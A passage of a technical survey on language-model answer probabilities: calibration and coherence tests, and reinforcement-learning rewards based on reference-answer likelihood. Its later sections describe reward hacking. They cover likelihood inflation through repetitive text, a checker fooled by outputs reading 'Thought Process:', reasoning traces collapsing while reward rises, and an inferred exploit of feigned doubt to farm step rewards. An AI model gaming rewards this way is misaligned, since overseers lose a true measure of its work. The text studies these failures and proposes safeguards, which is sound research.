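AUROC = 0.5 + (rate for right answers − rate for wrong answers) / 2

For the science problems this gives 0.719. Iwase and colleagues compute the AUROC separately for each problem and then average, so a method can't score higher just by recognizing easy problems. Their method had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. The five baselines included measures of token confidence, the model's stated confidence and its probability that its own answer is true. None was a forced-answer readout at the same cut point, so the study doesn't show whether resampling works better than forcing an answer.

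Weighting votes among many traces with the method matched the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens in the median case. Iwase and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best-calibrated confidence signal improved voting the least. This can happen because a signal that gave every trace the model's success rate on that problem would be perfectly calibrated but would weight every vote equally.

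A reproduced answer may still be wrong. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers. Resampling measures how consistently a trace leads to the same answer, which predicts correctness only to the extent that the model's consistent answers tend to be right.

Studies disagree about whether resampling from the question alone gives calibrated probabilities when a model reasons at length. Müller and colleagues compared four confidence methods on long responses and found that only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues also sampled answers, grouped them by meaning, and found that base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format. They had predicted this pattern because their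 theory requires a model to be able to estimate each answer's probability before it starts writing.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately, and one of their main summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. That correlation would be perfect even if accuracy were always half the stated confidence, so it can't settle the disagreement. Their calibration plots are better evidence.

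### A claim and its negation

Coherence tests need no reference answers, because they check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a claim followed from them, then asked the same about its negation. For each question, they rescaled the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" to sum to 1, then added the two "YES" probabilities. If the premises are consistent, they can't imply both a claim and its negation, so the sum shouldn't exceed 1.

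The table gives the average sum over 204 logic problems, with three pairs of allowed replies.

| Model | Yes/No | True/False | Entailed/Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.70 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Phi-2 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

TinyLlama's sum exceeded 1 on every problem, so its probabilities can't be coherent beliefs about what follows from the premises. Using different reply words changed the sums but not the order of the models.

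A sum below 1 isn't incoherent, since the premises may not settle the question, as in 62 of the 204 problems. Qwen2.5-3B's average sum after rescaling was 0.12, so it gave "NO" an average of about 94% on each question. Mohammad and Hasan treat a low sum as a refusal to commit, which would make the model's coherence empty, but 94% on "NO" is a firm denial that either statement follows. The model's answers were mostly coherent but often wrong, because its probabilities implied "uncertain" for more than nine in ten problems, whatever the correct label was.

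The same test could be useful at a cut point, where rescaled letter probabilities automatically sum to 1 and so can't reveal this kind of incoherence. The experimenter could ask in separate prompts whether B is the correct answer and whether B is not the correct answer. Exactly one of these is true, so the two "yes" probabilities should sum to 1. A sum of 1.4 would show that they can't both be the beliefs of a coherent reasoner. A sum of 1 would prove much less, since a model that gave 0.5 to every question would also pass.

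### Predictable changes of belief

Coherence over time is harder to test. To check for the martingale property, He and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes in a model's expressed beliefs:

change in belief = *β*₀ + *M* × current belief + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the property holds. A positive slope means higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. With *M* = 0.1, a belief of 0.8 should gain 0.05 more at the next step than a belief of 0.3.

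When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from an online forum. On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

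A second model rated these beliefs from the text. Random errors in its rating of the starting belief would tend to lower the slope, because a rating that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, so they are unlikely to explain the positive slopes. A slope of zero doesn't prove that changes are unpredictable. If every belief rose by 0.1 at each step, the slope would be zero but the changes would be perfectly predictable.

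Researchers could fit the same line to forced-answer readouts, but a positive slope might only reflect the model's progress on the problem.

Good calibration does not guarantee that changes are unpredictable. Suppose half of a set of claims are true. An early readout assigns probability 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one, and a later readout assigns 0.5 to them all. Both readouts are perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who saw the early values could predict every change. A readout can also be badly calibrated without changing predictably, as when it stays at 0.5 for claims that are true 80% of the time.

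## Training experiments that reward answer probability

The experiments in earlier sections measured answer probabilities without trying to change them. Since 2025, several research groups have trained reasoning models to raise these probabilities. This training rewards anything that raises the probability, whether or not the reasoning improves, so it is a severe test of what the probability measures.

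Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model when a program finds that its final answer is correct. Programs can check numbers and code, but few free-form answers in law or chemistry. A second language model can check these, but it takes up memory, and the trained model may learn to fool it. A likelihood reward needs only a reference answer. After the model writes a trace and an answer, the training software replaces its answer with the reference answer, and one run of the model gives the reference answer's probability. According to *DARL* (2026), methods that use this reward assume that capable models can evaluate their own outputs.

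The reward is a forced-answer readout for a single string, taken at the end of a trace. The model ends its reasoning on its own, so the readout doesn't interrupt unfinished work, but scoring only one string still causes errors.

### Five rewards from the same token probabilities

Let *x* be the question, *z* the finished trace and *a*\* the reference answer, which has *n* tokens. The model gives these tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each conditioned on *x*, *z* and the answer's earlier tokens. Their product, *p*, is the probability of the whole answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after trace 1, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after trace 2.

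| Reward | Formula | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | *p* = *p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Log-probability | log *p* | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Log-probability per token | (log *p*) / *n* | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Group log-probability (JEPO) | log of the average *p* in a group of traces | −3.97 | −3.97 |

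*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced JEPO. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares all five. It also mentions NOVER, which uses the geometric mean of the tokens' perplexities. If a token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, NOVER ranks traces in the same order as the log-probability per token.

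VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from exact matching. Suppose a checker pays 1 if the model's sampled answer is the same string as the reference and 0 otherwise. For a given trace, the expected payment is

Σₐ P(*a* | *x*, *z*) × 1[*a* = *a*\*] = P(*a*\* | *x*, *z*) = *p*

because every other answer contributes zero. If *p* is 0.3, the checker pays 1 in 30% of samples, while VeriFree pays 0.3 every time. This removes the luck of the draw, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the training updates have no more variance than those based on sampled answers. The equality holds only if a single string counts as correct. If the reference is "8/5", a mathematical checker would also accept "1.6", but VeriFree gives no credit for its probability.

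During training, the model writes several traces for each question. A trace becomes more likely if its reward is above the average of the others and less likely if it is below. JEPO gives the whole group one score, so for each trace it compares that score with the group's score without that trace. In the table, this gives −0.51 for trace 1 and 1.10 for trace 2.

JEPO averages probabilities before taking the logarithm because averaging log-probabilities penalizes uneven results. Suppose half of one model's traces lead to a *p* of 0.9 and half to 0.1, while a second model's traces always lead to 0.35. The first model is right 50% of the time, but its average log-probability is −1.20, worse than the second model's −1.05. With one good and one bad trace from the first model in a group, JEPO takes the logarithm of their average, 0.5, and gets −0.69, which puts the more accurate model ahead.

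### Two ways for the reward to rise

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward most steeply, the gradient (∇). The expected VeriFree reward is the sum of P(*z* | *x*) × P(*a*\* | *x*, *z*) over all traces, so the product rule splits its gradient in two:

∇(expected *p*) = average over traces of *p* × [∇ log P(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log P(*a*\* | *x*, *z*)]

The reasoning term, ∇ log P(*z* | *x*), makes well-rewarded traces more likely. The answer term, ∇ log P(*a*\* | *x*, *z*), makes the reference answer more likely after whatever trace the model has written. With the log-probability as the reward, the gradient is

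∇(expected log *p*) = average over traces of [log *p* × ∇ log P(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log P(*a*\* | *x*, *z*)]

With the log-probability reward, the answer term has a weight of 1 instead of *p*. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the correct answer is 6, but the trace ends with "a total of 7 apples". If *p* is 0.001 after this trace, VeriFree gives the answer term almost no weight, while the log-probability reward trains the model at full weight to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't match its reasoning, but their experiments don't test this directly.

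The reward can rise without any improvement in the reasoning. Even if the model keeps writing the same traces, the answer term alone could raise *p* on a training question from 0.01 to 0.5. The readout would correctly measure the model's higher probability of writing the reference answer, but nothing in the trace would have caused the increase.

The answer term is optional. RLPR omits it and trains the model only on its own trace and answer. Tang and colleagues give the term a weight of at most about 0.01 for short mathematical answers and about 1 for longer ones. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) compared a log-probability reward without this term to an ordinary reward for correct answers, using the same training data. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 28.8% to 31.5% with either reward. On four general benchmarks, it was 36.4% with the log-probability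 reward and 34.6% with the ordinary one. A likelihood reward can therefore improve the model's own answers without directly training it on the reference string.

### What each formula inherits from scoring

The rewards have the same weaknesses as the corresponding readout scores.

| Reward | Main scoring distortion |
|---|---|
| Probability | Close to zero for long answers |
| Log-probability | One improbable token can dominate, and long answers have larger rewards |
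| Log-probability per token | Predictable tokens dilute a decisive one |
| Mean token probability | Can rise while the probability of the whole answer falls |
| Group log-probability | The same as for the log-probability, although good traces can outweigh bad ones |

All five count only the probability of the reference answer's exact wording, so surface form competition affects them too. As with readout curves, this does little harm to the log-probability rewards if the reference wording has the same share of the right answer's total probability in every trace, because training compares traces for the same question. For VeriFree, a small share also shrinks the rewards, which slows learning on that question.

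A share that varies between traces is more harmful. If one trace leads the model to write "8/5" and an equally good one leads it to write "1.6", all five formulas give a higher reward to the trace that leads to the reference's wording. Tang and colleagues point out that adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would solve this but usually takes too much computation. Zhou and colleagues tried it on mathematics by collecting equivalent answers from a trained model, and accuracy improved only slightly. However, mathematical answers can be worded in fewer ways than prose answers, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, reports that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

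Where the trace is split from the answer also affects training. Zhou and colleagues have the model open its answer with a tag in angle brackets. They end the trace just before the closing bracket because the tokenizer may merge that bracket with the text that follows. When they split after the bracket instead, training became unstable and accuracy was lower.

### Five rewards compared on short answers

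Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter chat models, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on short-answer mathematics problems from MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). For each problem, the models wrote 32 traces. The baselines were an ordinary reward for correct answers and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the reference answer without reasoning first. Each table cell shows the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding, then with sampling at temperature 1.

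| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
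| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards did about equally well. The paper's text reports that every likelihood reward did better than the ordinary one, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR the two log-probability rewards did slightly worse. The figures are averages of only two runs, so differences of a point mean little.

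Under sampling, the log-probability rewards lost 9 to 14 points and the probability reward lost at most about 3. A small example explains most of this pattern. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions on which A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and it gives A the probability *q*. Its expected probability reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

which is highest at *q* = 1. Its expected log-probability reward, 0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), is highest at *q* = 0.6. Greedy decoding chooses A and is right 60% of the time in both cases. Sampling is also right 60% of the time when *q* is 1, but only 52% of the time when *q* is 0.6.

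The choice of reward therefore affects what a later readout means. The probability reward pushes the model towards certainty about its best guess, while the log-probability reward is a proper score, so it pushes *q* towards the chance of being right. The perplexity of the reference answers, which would be 1 for perfect prediction, fits this account. It ended between 1.6 and 2.3 with the log-probability reward, between 5.9 and 15.3 with the probability reward, and between 8 and 35 with the ordinary reward. But perplexity depends only on the probability given to the reference answer, so these results don't establish that the models were well calibrated.

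Kwiatkowski and colleagues also ran JEPO with groups of four traces and found no strong difference between it and the log-probability reward under greedy decoding. Tang and colleagues had found JEPO noticeably better on MATH, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe that result came from sampling at temperature 1.

### Long answers and the disappearing trace

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the same two models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs (NuminaProof) and about 50,000 general instructions with mostly long answers (Alpaca). No program can grade these, so they measured the perplexity of the reference answers. The table lists each perplexity followed by the average trace length in tokens. The supervised baseline's five tokens are all formatting.

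| Training | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
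| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, because the probability of a long text is so small that it provides almost no training signal. Before training, Qwen's average log-probability was about −1.18 per token, so a 200-token proof had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰³.

The other rewards matched supervised training, but the reasoning almost disappeared. With the log-probability reward, Qwen's traces on proofs fell from 226 tokens to 5. This is the clearest observed case of a likelihood reward rising without better reasoning, since the reference answers became as probable as they would have with no trace. Rewarding the mean token probability shortened the traces just as much, although the paper emphasizes the effect of log-probability rewards.

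The log-probability rewards also shortened traces on the mathematics problems at first, but there the length recovered. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, the final traces averaged 533 tokens with the log-probability reward and 454 with the ordinary reward.

The initial drop probably occurred because, before training, the reference answer tended to be less probable after longer traces, so the log-probability reward favored short traces from the start. This correlation wasn't visible in the probability reward because it squeezes very small values together. To preserve the reasoning, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model and a penalty for short traces. Both kept the traces longer but made the results worse. In another experiment, they first trained a model to predict the answers with a trace present, then started reinforcement learning. This stabilized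 trace length, but the final result only matched supervised training.

They suggest that the benefits of reasoning may take longer to learn, or that a model can do the necessary work internally while it writes a long answer. Results from Tang and colleagues give the first suggestion some support. Their JEPO models eventually did better than supervised training on long answers, in runs that lasted about ten times as long and used larger batches. Whether the trace disappears may therefore depend on the training budget.

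The two groups also disagree about length normalization. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO works poorly on proofs when they divide the log-probability by the answer's length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found only a small difference between the two plain log-probability rewards on proofs, with perplexities of 3.04 and 3.06 for Llama.

### Why RLPR uses an average

Yu and colleagues chose the mean token probability because the product of the token probabilities is too sensitive to a single token. In their example, the product is five times as high after trace 2 as after trace 1, but the mean hardly changes. They argue that such jumps often reflect small differences, such as the choice between synonyms. That is sometimes true, but if the first token is the decisive digit of a number, the model has become five times as likely to write the right answer.

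In their experiment, the mean worked much better than the product on data that wasn't limited to short answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the mean scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, and 56.5% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. With the product, it scored 33.5% and 34.2%, worse than before training. VeriFree also uses the product, but only on answers shorter than seven tokens and with an answer term. When they reran VeriFree with the same base model, the trained model scored 47.6% and 49.0%. The product is therefore usable on short answers, as the results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest.

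VeriFree was more sensitive to prompt wording than RLPR in a smaller test with three prompt templates. RLPR did about equally well with each template, but VeriFree was 8 points behind with one of them partway through training.

RLPR also corrects for how easy the reference answer is to guess. It computes the same mean token probability without any reasoning, *r*₀, subtracts it from the score after the trace, *r*, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

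reward = clip(*r* − *r*₀, 0, 1)

If an answer's probability starts at *r*₀ = 0.6 and a trace raises it to 0.7, the trace earns 0.1. Since *r*₀ is the same for every trace on a question, it cancels if training then subtracts the group's average reward. Only the clipping, which sets negative rewards to zero, can then affect how the traces compare. For example, if *r*₀ is 0.5, traces that reach 0.2 and 0.4 both earn zero, although the second is better. Leaving out the *r*₀ correction lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva. The clipping may have caused that difference, perhaps by changing which questions RLPR drops because their rewards vary too little.

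To check the reward itself, Yu and colleagues had people grade eight responses to each question. They kept 100 questions with both right and wrong responses, half general and half mathematical, and compared responses to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result. On the general questions, Gupta and Joshi report an AUC of about 0.90 for the reward. A rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.61, mostly because it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, and a model trained as a checker had an AUC of 0.69. On the mathematical questions, the rule-based checker already had an AUC of 0.95.

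This is good evidence that the probability of the reference answer separates right responses from wrong ones. However, the reward needs the reference answer, so it can't be used in the same way on a question whose answer nobody knows. The graded responses also came from a model that others had already released, so the test doesn't show whether the reward stays accurate as a model is trained to maximize it.

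### Likelihood inflation

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, observed such a failure during training. They rewarded the likelihood of whole responses, not of forced answers. Their models had to fulfill a request while meeting constraints that a program could check, such as including exactly five numbers. A reward for the constraints alone led the models to neglect the request. The researchers therefore added a bonus for responses that a frozen copy of the original model found likely given the request alone:

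bonus = 0.1 × exp(average log-likelihood per token)

Responses got the bonus only if they met at least one constraint. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. Another model graded response quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
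| With likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The bonus raised the log-likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and the responses became long and repetitive. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. The bonus rewards repetition because the log-likelihood is averaged over the response's length. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so it raises the average. For example, if a response has 100 tokens with a log-likelihood of −2 each, adding 400 repetitive tokens at −0.1 each raises the average from −2 to −0.48, even though the total falls from −200 to −240.

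Quality had already fallen to 2.16 with the constraint reward alone, so the bonus doesn't account for the whole loss. The bonus replaced terse, unhelpful responses with long, repetitive ones, even though the higher likelihood added only about 0.03 to the reward, compared with up to 1 for meeting the constraints.

This exploit doesn't directly apply to VeriFree or RLPR. In the experiment, the model wrote the text whose likelihood was scored, so it could make that text predictable. VeriFree and RLPR score the likelihood of a fixed reference answer, so repetition in the trace helps only if it makes that answer more probable.

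### Rewards for each step

A single reward at the end of a trace doesn't identify which steps helped. Several methods therefore reward each step's "information gain". In the simplest version, *S*ᵢ is the probability of the reference answer after step *i*, and the step earns

*g*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ₋₁

Added up over a trace with *n* steps, everything between the start and the end cancels:

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ = *S*ₙ − *S*₀

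The sum telescopes, so steps that lower the probability and then restore it add no net reward. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proves this property for its own measure, the reduction in a model's uncertainty, and uses it to justify rewarding individual retrieval steps.

The protection disappears if the reward ignores losses. Suppose the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again.

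| Step | Probability after the step | Plain gain | Gain with losses set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each further round of doubt and recovery would add 0.3 to the reward. A model could exploit this by repeatedly questioning a right answer and then returning to it, which would look like careful checking. This exploit is inferred from the arithmetic, not observed in training. RLPR's clipping prevents it because RLPR clips one difference for the whole trace instead of one for each step.

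Random error would have a similar effect. As noted earlier, two 16-sample estimates of an unchanging 50–50 split differ by 0.14 on average. If drops in probability count as zero, this noise alone adds about 0.07 to the reward per step, or 2.1 over 30 steps, which is more than the largest possible real gain of 1. This result is also derived rather than measured.

Published methods define gains in different ways. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) gives lower or negative rewards to steps that leave uncertainty unchanged or increase it. *IG-Search* (2026) trains models that search for documents. It defines a step's gain as the log-probability of the reference answer given the retrieved documents, minus the average log-probability given random documents. Because it compares each step with its own set of random documents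 instead of with the previous step, the gains generally don't add up to the total change in log-probability from start to finish.

*IG-Search* also averages the log-probabilities of alternative correct answers, which favors spreading probability evenly across different wordings. Suppose "USA" has a probability of 0.6 and an equally valid longer name has 0.001. The average log-probability is −3.71. If each name had a probability of 0.3, the average would be −1.20, although the total probability of a correct answer would be almost the same. Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm would avoid this.

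*PRInTS* (2025) measures a step's gain by letting the model continue several times from before the step and several times from after it, then comparing how often the continuations reach the correct answer. It doesn't force an answer. If the steps and continuations come from the same model, this success rate is a martingale, so the expected gain of the model's next step is zero. A step earns a positive score only if it is better than the model's average next step.

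Gains in forced-answer probability lack this property, so even a routine multiplication can receive a large reward. Scalena and colleagues found that much of the rise often comes in one sentence. Rewarding these gains would therefore give that sentence most of the credit and give little to the setup before it or the checking after it. Scoring with free continuations can credit useful preparation earlier.

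### Replies and safeguards

Models trained with likelihood rewards give better answers when graded independently, which is a good reply to the objection that the reward can rise without the answers improving. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for a reward from a trained checking model. At 4 billion parameters, VeriFree scored 63.5% and the checking-model reward 63.0%. At 1.7 billion, they scored 46.9% and 47.0%. Training on questions without any mathematics also improved mathematics scores, a gain that memorizing reference answers couldn't explain.

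The supervised baseline of Kwiatkowski and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training directly on short mathematical answers slightly lowered accuracy, while every likelihood reward at least doubled it under greedy decoding. The gains on these problems therefore depended on the reasoning traces. On long answers, however, the supervised baseline did as well as the likelihood rewards.

Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between VeriFree's average reward and MMLU-Pro accuracy during training, and recommend the reward as a measure of reasoning ability. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because reward and accuracy both rose during training and would correlate even if part of the rise in reward came from the answer term.

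Rewarding the probability of a fixed reference answer also prevents some exploits that work on a checking model. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the checking model accepted. With a likelihood reward, the phrase would be rewarded only if it made the reference answer more probable.

Yoon and colleagues tested a ceiling on likelihood to counter likelihood inflation. They scored two responses from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without, by their likelihood given the request alone. A new response gets the bonus only if its likelihood lies between these two values, and it loses its whole reward if its likelihood exceeds the upper one. With the ceiling, Qwen3-1.7B met 28.8% of the constraints, with a quality of 4.01 and an average length of 550 tokens. Without the ceiling, quality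 fell to 3.51 and length rose to 780 tokens. The model met more of the constraints, 41.4%, when trained with the constraint reward alone. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model also preserved quality, but the model then met only 23.0% of the constraints. A similar ceiling might help with rewards for reference answers, but these experiments didn't test that.

Tang and colleagues found that they needed a separate penalty for format. They subtract 10 points when a response lacks the phrase that introduces the final answer, and smaller penalties made training less stable. Late in one JEPO run, the share of answers that a mathematical checker accepted fell slightly. They attribute this drop to the difference between the likelihood objective and the checker's standard.

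Researchers can notice such a decline only with a second measure. Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a trusted grade alongside the training reward and measuring the reward's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The long-answer experiments show that trace length is another useful warning sign for likelihood rewards. Researchers could also replace some traces with reasoning about other questions, a control that Carlon and colleagues used. If the reference answer stays just as probable, the reward is no longer measuring what the trace contributes.
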